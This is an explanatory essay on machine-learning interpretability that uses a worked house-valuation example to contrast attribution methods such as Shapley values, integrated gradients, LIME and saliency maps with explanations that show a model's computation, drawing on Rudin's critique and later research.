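# Naming the Inputs That Influenced a Decision and Explaining the Computation That Used Them

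## Three ways to answer why a decision came out as it did

Some explanations of a decision name the inputs that influenced it, such as the income on a loan application or a shadow on an X-ray. Others show the computation, which is the steps the decision-maker took to turn those inputs into the result. Many common tools for explaining complicated computer models only name the inputs, and researchers disagree about how much that explains.

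In an invented example, three decision-makers each value a house at $400,000. It has 3,000 square feet of floor area and a quality grade of 5, a score for how well it was built. All three value a smaller house nearby, with 2,000 square feet and a grade of 4, at $260,000. The owner of the larger house asks each of them why they valued it at $400,000.

One decision-maker is a computer program that answers only with its estimate of the house's price. To check the estimate, the owner can do little except wait to see what the house sells for or pay for another opinion. If the figure looks wrong, the owner can't point to a specific mistake because the program gives no reasons. To value the neighbour's house, the owner would have to run the program again.

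Suppose the explanation for the same program's valuation is a list of inputs in which floor area mattered most, quality grade came next, and everything else on file hardly counted. If the file has the floor area wrong, the owner knows that the mistake is in the most important input and can ask for a new valuation. If the owner's surname had ranked near the top, that alone would be grounds for a complaint. But the owner cannot learn from the list how much the program thought a square foot was worth, or whether an extra grade adds as much to a small house as to a large one. A bare ranking does not even show whether the grade pushed the price up or down. Some methods attach a dollar amount to each input, which shows the direction and size of its effect for this house but not the rule for pricing another. For the neighbour's house, the owner knows which facts to look up but cannot work out a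 price from them.

The remaining decision-maker is a human appraiser, who compares the owner's house with two recent sales. A 2,800-square-foot house of grade 5 sold for $382,000, and the appraiser adds $18,000 because it is 200 square feet smaller than the owner's, at $90 a square foot. A 3,000-square-foot house of grade 4 sold for $350,000, and the appraiser adds $50,000 because it is one grade lower. Both come to $400,000, though real sales rarely agree exactly. The owner can look up the sales and redo the sums, or object that the grade 4 house backs onto a motorway. An objection has a definite effect on the estimate. For example, using $100 a square foot instead of $90 raises the estimate from the first sale to $402,000. The owner can also price the neighbour's house without the appraiser, by starting from the $350,000 sale and subtracting $90 for each of 1,000 square feet to get $260,000.

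This answer is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain where the $90 came from. For *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) interviewed five real-estate professionals about AI explanations modelled on appraisal. One said that comparable sales with adjustments would let appraisers "quickly verify and understand the reasoning". Another said of the adjustment rules that "we only use them, not derive them". So an appraiser may be passing on a rate they could not defend. Still, the owner can see the rate and challenge it, which the list does not allow.

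Rudin (2018) stated the complaint about lists most sharply, in a workshop paper titled *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The paper criticized saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over a picture to mark the pixels that most affected a program's decision. Like the owner's list, a saliency map names inputs, but they are pixels rather than floor area and grade. Rudin allowed that a map can help a user find the parts of a picture that do not matter, but objected that it "leaves out all information about how relevant information is being used". A longer version, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and added a picture for which the maps for "dog" and "flute" look essentially the same.

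The objection that naming the influential inputs doesn't explain a decision has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, grants that methods for naming inputs indicate which ones matter, "but not necessarily how the model processes and leverages them". It also recommends these methods for triage, debugging and a first audit, so the objection is compatible with finding lists of inputs useful. Rudin goes much further, concluding that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and build ones that need no separate explanation. One can accept the objection without accepting that conclusion.

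### Models, black boxes and faithful explanations

In this literature, a model is a rule that takes facts about a case, called inputs, and returns a result. People write some models by hand, but in machine learning a program searches for the rule. To estimate prices, for example, the program adjusts the rule until its estimates are close to the prices of thousands of past sales.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. These two problems call for different remedies. Suppose the house program is a neural network, a model made of very many simple arithmetic units, and its makers have published every number in it. Anyone can see which inputs it takes, and experts can run it and examine its parts, but nobody can follow the whole computation. Now suppose the program is instead two lines of arithmetic that a vendor keeps secret.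 Anyone allowed to see it could follow it, but outsiders may not even be able to run it on test cases.

Rudin's example of a model that is secret but understandable is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin argues, based on its documentation, that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a simple secret formula, so a vendor who wants to keep the secret has a reason to complicate it. If secrecy is the only obstacle to understanding a model, the obvious solution is to disclose it. Explanation is a harder problem for models that remain baffling after disclosure.

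An interpretable model is one built under constraints so that people can follow it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the constraints must suit the subject and can differ dramatically between subjects. For house prices, the makers might allow only a handful of inputs, or require that extra floor area never lowers the price. Interpretability is a matter of degree, since a model that obeys the rule about floor area may be hard to follow in every other respect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, which is closer to what the owner needs. The appraiser's two rates do well by that standard. The survey uses "attribution" much more narrowly, to mean splitting one prediction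 into a contribution from each input.

An after-the-fact explanation, such as the owner's list, comes from a separate method that someone applies to a finished model. Rudin defines it more narrowly, as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does. Saliency maps fit that definition badly because they do not replicate anything, but Rudin criticizes them too. Developers still disagree about whether to explain a model afterwards or build the explanation in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build it into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it under constraints that let people trace its output to words in the input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data. They object to explaining a model afterwards because nobody trained the model to make the explanation a valid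 way to understand it.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper describes the danger that a judge will read a convincing explanation of a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and mistake it for the program's reasoning. Human experts' explanations can mislead in the same way. For example, an appraiser who settled on $400,000 first and then looked for sales to support it has given the owner a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

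An explanation can predict a program's outputs accurately and still be unfaithful to how the program computes them. Suppose a second model reproduces the house program's prices almost perfectly from the number of bathrooms, because big houses tend to have more of them, but the program never takes bathrooms as an input. "Your bathrooms raised the price" would then be a false account of the program. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake. ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

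Rudin also argues that no after-the-fact explanation can be completely faithful, because one that was would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This seems right for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to narrower statements. "The program never uses the number of bathrooms" describes a small part of the computation and can be exactly true. A list of influential inputs might also be faithful about the part it describes, in which case its problem is that it covers so little.

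### Explaining the model and explaining houses

Someone can explain a model perfectly even if the model is wrong about houses. The 2019 article allows for this by using "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. The workshop paper's definition lacked this distinction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) observed the difference while studying something else in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked people to price apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its output. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and worked well enough on ordinary apartments, accounting for 82% of the variation in prices. But it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two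 bathrooms, even though nothing about the formula was hidden or hard to follow.

People who could see the formula did not catch this more often. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw a two-input version of the formula were better at predicting its output. Yet when the researchers showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. The researchers suspect information overload, because the gap nearly disappeared when they added a note pointing out the odd layouts. In another of the experiments, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. The participants were laypeople recruited online,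 and appraisers might do better. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that the house owner will check the appraiser's sums just because they are available. Rudin and colleagues note that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

The two kinds of explanation also serve different people. The owner who disputes a valuation wants to audit the program, while an economist studying what buyers pay for space uses the program only to learn about the market. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that research on interpretability often conflates these goals. In their example, a one-input formula predicts that Portuguese school students score 0.77 of a point more in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese. A researcher can read that number as an estimate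 about students, so long as the formula predicts well and its assumptions hold. A neural network using all the recorded attributes predicted better, cutting the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual internal numbers don't correspond to anything about the students.

The choice of goal can change which inputs are listed as influential. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input. One way of scoring influence gave it zero, but another gave it some of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

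Chen and colleagues see a use for both scores. Someone refused a loan needs to know how the bank's model treats their inputs. In the researchers' simulation, applicants who changed the inputs ranked highest by the model-only scores cut their predicted risk of default much faster than those who followed the other scores. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has no particular interest in the model. When the researchers made a simulated response depend on 40 genes out of 1,000, the scores that spread credit among correlated inputs identified more of the 40. The house owner, like the loan applicant, needs to know about the program. But "floor area mattered most" could describe either the program or the housing market, and the owner cannot tell which without knowing how the list's maker measured influence.

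## What it means for an input to be influential

Suppose the house program sets its prices with this formula, in thousands of dollars, with area in thousands of square feet:

price = 100 + 20 × area × grade

The owner's house comes to 100 + 20 × 3 × 5 = 400, and the neighbour's to 100 + 20 × 2 × 4 = 260. Although we can see the whole program, the question of how much floor area influenced the $400,000 has several correct answers, because researchers measure influence in several ways.

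### Scoring one house several ways

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At grade 5, the price rises by 20 × 5 = 100 for each unit of area, or $100 a square foot. At 3,000 square feet, it rises by 20 × 3 = 60 for each grade. These two numbers have different units, so comparing them doesn't show which input matters more. If the file recorded area in single square feet, the gradient for area would be 0.1, smaller than the 60 for grade.

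A gradient also describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would drop to 0 if the input did. If the house program stopped raising the price for space beyond 2,500 square feet, area would have a gradient of zero for the owner's house, even though much of the house's price would still come from its size.

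Another approach is to reset one input to its value in a reference input and see how far the output falls. If the neighbour's house is the reference, resetting area to 2,000 square feet lowers the price by 100, to 300, and resetting grade to 4 lowers it by 60, to 340. These drops match the gradients only because the houses differ by one unit in each input and the price changes at a steady rate when only one input moves. The drops add up to 160, but the two houses differ in price by only 140.

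The extra 20 comes from the multiplication in the formula. If we start from the neighbour's house, more space alone would add 80 and a better grade alone would add 40. The remaining 20 appears only when both change, because space is worth more in a better-built house. Resetting either input removes that 20, so adding the two drops together counts it twice.

The Shapley value, based on a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids the double counting. It is calculated by changing the reference house into the owner's house one input at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's contribution. Area adds 80 if it changes first and 100 if it changes after grade, for an average of 90. Grade adds 40 if it changes first and 60 if it changes second, for an average of 50. These scores add up to 140 because the steps in every order take the price from 260 to 400.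 The method can require a lot of computing. A file with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to price, so programs that compute Shapley values, such as those in the SHAP family, often work from a sample.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, changes all the inputs together. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the house, averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the amount the input changed. As grade rises from 4 to 5, area's gradient rises from 80 to 100. In symbols, area's score is

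(3 − 2) × ∫₀¹ 20(4 + t) dt = 90

where t runs from 0 at the neighbour's house to 1 at the owner's. Grade's gradient rises from 40 to 60 as area grows, so its score is 50. These scores also have to add up to 140, because each small rise in price along the line splits into a part from area and a part from grade.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for this formula but not for every formula. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output that equals the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Along the straight line from start to end, the input that ends at 1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, since neither can raise the output without the other. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

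LIME, another common method, approximates the program's behaviour near the house with a linear formula. It makes altered copies of the file, runs the program on each, and fits the formula to the results, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's slopes are the scores. Suppose there are four copies, each with 500 square feet more or less than the owner's house and half a grade more or less. The program prices them at 325, 375, 415 and 485, and the best fit has slopes of 100 for area and 60 for grade. If the copies are instead the four combinations of the two houses' areas and grades, the slopes are 90 and 50, so the scores depend on the choice of copies.

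### Changing the reference house

The scores of 90 and 50 explain why the owner's house costs more than the neighbour's. The scores change with a different reference house, even though the program and its estimate stay the same. For each reference house in this table, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores, shown in thousands of dollars.

| Reference house | Its price | Score for area | Score for grade | Total |
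|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 square feet, grade 4 | 260 | +90 | +50 | +140 |
| 3,000 square feet, grade 4 | 340 | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| 4,000 square feet, grade 4 | 420 | −90 | +70 | −20 |
| No floor area, grade 0 | 100 | +150 | +150 | +300 |

Floor area can therefore raise the price, lower it or have no effect, depending on the reference house. None of these answers is wrong, but an owner who sees only "area: −90" can't tell that the comparison was with a bigger house. The same thing happens outside toy formulas. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes research in which integrated gradients, applied to the same model and example, gave most inputs opposite signs depending on whether the reference was all zeros or an average. The survey argues that such methods should behave this way, as long as people report which reference they used.

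### Changing the file and changing the house

All these scores describe the program's estimate. Changing the floor area in the file from 3,000 to 3,100 square feet would raise the estimate by $10,000, but building a 100-square-foot extension might raise the sale price by much less. If the large houses among the past sales also tended to be near good schools, part of that $10,000 may reflect what buyers paid to be near the schools. The survey warns that treating an attribution as a real-world cause requires separate assumptions about how the data arose.

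An attribution can mislead readers even about the program. Area's Shapley value is 90, but another 1,000 square feet would raise the estimate by 100. According to the survey, published applied papers have mistaken an input's score for the amount the prediction would change if that input increased by one unit.

### From house files to pictures

When a model labels pictures, the inputs are pixels and the output is usually a score for one label, such as "dog". The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the dog score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

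Covering part of the picture is equivalent to resetting an input. A program slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the dog score falls at each position. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, notes that the resulting map depends on the settings for the covering. The score may also fall because the network has never processed a picture with a grey square in it, whatever the square covers. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason to distrust tests that alter pixels.

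Grad-CAM uses the coarse grids found in a late layer of many image networks, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern appears. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the dog score with respect to the grid's values, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the picture. This produces a smooth map of regions, but the map's values don't add up to the score.

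Integrated gradients needs a reference picture. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black one for object recognition, since networks give it scores near zero. But a black pixel doesn't differ from the reference, so it gets no credit, even if the network recognises a dog by its black nose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls an all-zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and recommends a blurred or average picture.

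### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can look sensible and have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by ruining networks and checking whether the maps changed. In one experiment, they replaced the learned numbers in a network that recognised objects in photographs with random ones, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. In another, they shuffled the labels on small pictures of digits and clothes before training, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Networks trained this way memorised over 95% of their training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a lot in both experiments.

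Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps together. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in a picture without using a network.

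The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several stages of randomisation. But the scores had lost their original signs almost at once, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, had fallen to about zero. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed these changes.

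Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the lingering shape to the step that multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the reference. With a black reference, that difference is the picture itself, so the picture's shape appears in the map whatever the gradients are. When they left out the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer of randomisation onwards. In a model that classified sentences as positive or negative, randomisation changed the scores with or without the multiplication.

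Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned the tests themselves in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that pure noise does very well on the randomisation test because two noisy maps never look alike. They also argued that a good map should not change completely when the later layers are scrambled. If the layers nearest the input filter out a patch of grass, the grass still cannot affect the output, so a faithful map will keep leaving it out. When the researchers instead blurred parts of each picture to see whether the network's score fell as the maps predicted, Guided Backprop did substantially better than gradients or integrated gradients.

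An earlier objection, unlike the argument about grass, covers the end of the 2018 experiment, when every layer was random and Guided Backprop's maps had still hardly changed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network's map might reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map must depend on the network, but think the 2018 test may be too weak to choose between methods.

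So I would not reject a method for failing the test on ordinary photographs. Passing is also little reassurance when noise passes too. Some researchers have since changed the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), for example, measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random.

### How far the methods agree

Area ranked first in every set of scores comparing the owner's house with the neighbour's. With real models, even the order often differs between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. In 86% of responses to a follow-up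 study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle such conflicts.

The problem persists in recent work. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a small pilot study, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps of blood smears. On average, two maps shared 58% of the area that at least one of them highlighted, and their rank correlation was 0.52. In one case, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining flaw at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely. The researchers would send cases with such disagreement to a human for review, which seems sensible.

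Some disagreement comes from what the model does with its inputs. In the house formula, the scores of 100 and 60 differ from the scores of 90 and 50 only because of the 20 that area and grade produce together. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of cases where explanations agree, shows that correlated inputs can cause disagreement even when the model just adds up their effects. Correlation is also why Chen and colleagues got two different scores for body mass index.

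Agreement between methods can be misleading too. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), a study of brain scans, integrated gradients had a correlation of at least 0.96 with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. Plain gradients had almost no correlation with either, or a slightly negative one. The two methods that agree both multiply by the input or its distance from the reference, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and the study cautions against treating it as confirmation.

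*Feature salience* (2026) found a bias that many attribution methods share. The researchers put watermarks on pictures and measured how much importance the methods gave the watermarks. At most 3% of the variation in importance was explained by whether the watermark had helped predict the label in training. When the researchers inverted the colours, so that the watermarks were dark, most methods switched from giving the marked area more importance to giving it less. If a user had checked one of these methods against another, any agreement could have reflected little more than brightness.

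Attributions also vary between models that make the same decisions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In one example, two models rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one and age for the other. Disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as linear models and models built from branching yes-or-no questions. A branching model, unlike a linear one, can make space worth more in a better-built house. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly reports that, for networks that judge whether images are authentic, Grad-CAM maps agreed much less between network designs than within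 one.

Thackshanaramana treats the explanation as a kind of lottery for the person affected, since it depends on which model an institution happened to choose. That is a fair complaint about the institution's choice, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed either model. Two models can both classify someone as high risk while weighting age and convictions quite differently, and faithful attributions should then differ too.

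## What a list of influential inputs leaves open

Even a faithful attribution might not explain a decision. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps is, in effect, that an explanation must say how the decision-maker used the relevant information, whereas an attribution shows only which information mattered and how much. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what an explanation must include. The claim about attributions is easier to test, because it concerns what someone can work out from a set of scores.

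In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the properties researchers want explanations to have, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write that a list of attributions "does not, in itself, provide a way to predict an output", whereas a formula or a set of rules does. They mention a common workaround, which is to keep the listed inputs, reset all the others to their reference values and run the model, but this requires having the model as well as the list.

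### Two formulas with the same scores

The house program multiplies area by grade:

price = 100 + 20 × area × grade

Suppose a rival program only adds:

price = 260 + 90 × (area − 2) + 50 × (grade − 4)

Both programs value the owner's house at 400 and the neighbour's at 260. With the neighbour's house as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give area 90 and grade 50 for each program. An owner who received the list "area +90, grade +50" could not tell which program it came from.

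The programs give different results for other houses, though. For a mansion of 4,000 square feet and grade 8, the multiplying program gives $740,000 and the adding program gives $640,000. A square foot is worth more in a better-built house under the multiplying program, but it is worth $90 in any house under the adding program. The list doesn't show this difference in how the programs use the information.

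Gradients do reflect it. At the owner's house, the multiplying program has gradients of 100 for area and 60 for grade, while the adding program has gradients of 90 and 50. A gradient therefore contains some information about how a program responds to its inputs, and the premise is too strong if it covers every kind of score. But the estimate and gradients at one house don't determine a program's estimates for other houses. The formula 400 + 100 × (area − 3) + 60 × (grade − 5) matches the multiplying program's estimate and gradients at the owner's house, yet it prices the mansion at 680 and the neighbour's house at 240.

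A second list would help too. If the owner asked for the mansion's Shapley values, again with the neighbour's house as the reference, the multiplying program would give 240 for each input, while the adding program would give 180 for area and 200 for grade. Someone who can request lists for many houses can therefore learn a lot about how a program works. Someone who already knew that the program adds a fixed amount per square foot and per grade could recover the whole formula from one list and the price of the reference house. The premise is most convincing for someone like the owner, who has one list about one decision and doesn't know the program's form.

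Another remedy is to score the joint effect of two inputs separately. The multiplying program's scores would then be 80 for area, 40 for grade and 20 for the two together, and the adding program's would be 90, 50 and 0. This longer list distinguishes the two programs but still does not determine the formula. Another program might add 80 for each extra unit of area and 40 for each extra grade, plus a flat bonus of 20 for any house with at least 3,000 square feet and a grade of at least 5. Its scores for the owner's house would match the multiplying program's, but it would price the mansion at only 600.

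The number of joint scores also grows quickly. A file with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is more than most owners would read. If the owner learned, in addition to the three scores, that the joint effect grows in proportion to both area and grade, they could write the full multiplying formula. But the list would then contain the computation, which is what Rudin wanted.

### What the scores provably cannot settle

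The ambiguity also arises outside invented formulas. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of it for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the scores for the first model are the sums of the scores for the other two. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, roughly one whose models can behave one way near the case in question and another way further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, someone who infers the model's behavior from the scores alone can do no better than guess at random.

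A program with a single input shows why. Suppose it prices houses by area alone, giving 260 for 2,000 square feet and 400 for 3,000. Completeness requires area's score to be 140, the difference between the two prices, whatever the program does with bigger houses. One such program might keep raising the price beyond 3,000 square feet, and another might start lowering it. The owner of a 3,000-square-foot house who wonders whether an extension would raise the estimate gets a score of 140 for both programs. Any rule for answering the question from that score gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for one of them. The proof uses linearity to help extend this result to models with many inputs.

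The theorems show that the scores can fail in this way, not that they always do. They also don't rule out several alternatives. A linear program's output changes at a constant rate, so a score of 140 for an extra 1,000 square feet means $140 a square foot everywhere. Gradients are not complete, and for small enough changes they give the right answer by definition. The simplest alternative is to run the program again with 3,100 square feet in the file. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that repeated runs like this can beat complex attribution methods once the user has a definite question.

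So an owner should not use SHAP or integrated gradients to predict what would happen if the house were different, unless they know something else about the program. The scores are still correct for the narrower purpose of dividing up the difference in price between this house and the reference house.

### Naming the wrong input

The argument against attributions applies even if they identify the information that mattered, but some after-the-fact explanations fail to do even that. In an example from Rudin, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could be fairly accurate while giving the person's race as the reason for predicting an arrest. A defendant who received that explanation would look for a race input that does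 not exist, and might never check whether the file had the right number of convictions.

Rudin thinks people should call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A summary that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of the people it describes.

This objection applies to imitations, but not to every attribution. A method that resets one input at a time and reruns the model will give race a score of exactly zero if the model never uses race as an input. Methods that share credit among correlated inputs may give it a nonzero score, as Chen and colleagues found when body mass index received credit for the output of a model that did not use it. But a zero for race doesn't show that the model doesn't discriminate. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that uses past arrests will reproduce that difference in its output,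 and the list will include only "criminal history".

Readers can also misinterpret a listed input that the model does use. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reports that many popular methods, including Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients, assign importance to suppressor variables. These inputs have no statistical association with what the model predicts, but they help the model by cancelling noise in another input.

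For example, suppose the floor areas in the house files include garages, and that the size of a garage has nothing to do with what buyers pay. A good program would subtract the garage from the recorded area and price what is left. For the same recorded area, a larger garage would then lower the estimate, so the garage would get a negative score. That score would be faithful, because the garage does lower the program's estimate. But an owner who read "garage: −15" would naturally think the program penalises garages, when it is only correcting a measurement. Someone would have to tell the owner about the subtraction to clear up the misunderstanding. I think this example supports the premise better than the imitation of the arrest model does, because nothing on the list is false.

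### Where a network looks and what it finds there

Saliency maps raise the same problem. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical, so the maps don't explain why the network should prefer one label to the other. Rudin adds that people who demonstrate saliency methods usually show only the map for the correct label. A viewer who sees a heat map over the dog feels reassured, although the network might produce the same map while getting every picture wrong.

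The maps may match for either of two reasons. The method may be insensitive to the label, in which case a better method would solve the problem. Or the network may use the same pixels for both labels, in which case both maps are right and the only difference is what the network does with those pixels. An ordinary photograph cannot show which explanation is true, because nobody knows which pixels the network uses for "flute".

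In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) made pictures in which they knew which parts influenced each label. They started with random noise and used the network itself to generate two small patches. Each patch raised the score for one label, and adding or removing it did not change the other label's score while the other patch was present. A good map should therefore move from one patch to the other when the label changes. The researchers measured how much the two maps overlapped, from 0 if the map moved completely to 1 if it did not move at all.

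| Method | Overlap between the maps for two labels |
|---|---|
| FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer | 0.93 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 |
| Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output | 0.04 |

A method can therefore distinguish between labels, so the problem with the husky and flute maps lies partly in the method that drew them. But not all the good results held up when the picture contained only one patch. Most of the methods then highlighted that patch even for a label it did not affect. Extremal Perturbation now made this mistake too, and only Grad-CAM clearly avoided it.

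A reliable contrast between two maps would help explain why the network chose "husky" over "flute", but only by pointing to places in the picture. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, illustrates this limit with a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The network might have responded to the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which is the time from the start of the spike to the end of the wave. A doctor would want to know which, but the map is the same for all three.

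Rudin allows that maps can show which parts of a picture the network ignores, and this use requires no knowledge of how the network treats the rest. If a hospital worries that its network is using a label printed in the corner of each X-ray, a map that leaves the corner blank is some reassurance, though how much depends on the method. In another test by Khakzar and colleagues, a picture contained two patches, and either one alone was enough to produce the full output. Extremal Perturbation tended to highlight just one. A user would have concluded that the network ignored the other patch, although the network could have relied on it just as well.

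### Naming concepts as well as places

Some researchers have responded by trying to name what the network found at each place. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map marks part of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. Their method traced the label mainly to two concepts, which they describe as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and so are ski pants, because people often wear them to clear snow. The network had apparently mistaken the astronaut's trousers for ski pants.

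To find such concepts, CRAFT first collects pictures that the network labels "shovel" and cuts them into smaller crops. It runs the crops through the network as far as some middle layer and records the activity there in a table, A, with a row for each crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, neither containing negative numbers, whose product is close to the original:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a pattern of activity, which the researchers treat as a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. A person names a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops have nothing obvious in common, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept and repeat the process at an earlier layer, which may split it into simpler concepts. CRAFT ranks the concepts by varying the amount of each one and measuring how much the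 network's output varies. It also draws a separate heat map for each concept.

This is more informative than a single map and gives the user a hypothesis about the astronaut to test on other pictures. But the result is still an attribution, to concepts instead of pixels. The ranking does not show whether dirt and ski pants each make the network more likely to answer "shovel" on their own, or only together, just as the scores of 90 and 50 did not show whether the house program added or multiplied.

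The names can also be wrong, because people choose them. A pattern that looks like ski pants to a researcher might represent any baggy pale fabric in the network. *FaCT* (2025) tested how easily 38 volunteers could find a meaning in a network's concepts by showing them the ten pictures that activated each concept most strongly. With only the pictures, some concepts scored 2.5 or less out of 5. These scores rose when the researchers added heat maps showing which part of each picture had activated the concept. Concepts from early layers improved most, including a curve whose score rose by 2.5 points. So heat maps can help people name concepts, even if they explain little by themselves.

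### Whether people can predict a model from its maps

If people can learn something about how a model works from attributions, studying them should help people predict what the model will do with new cases. Researchers call this simulatability. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites an early experiment in which saliency maps only weakly improved people's predictions of a network's output for new images.

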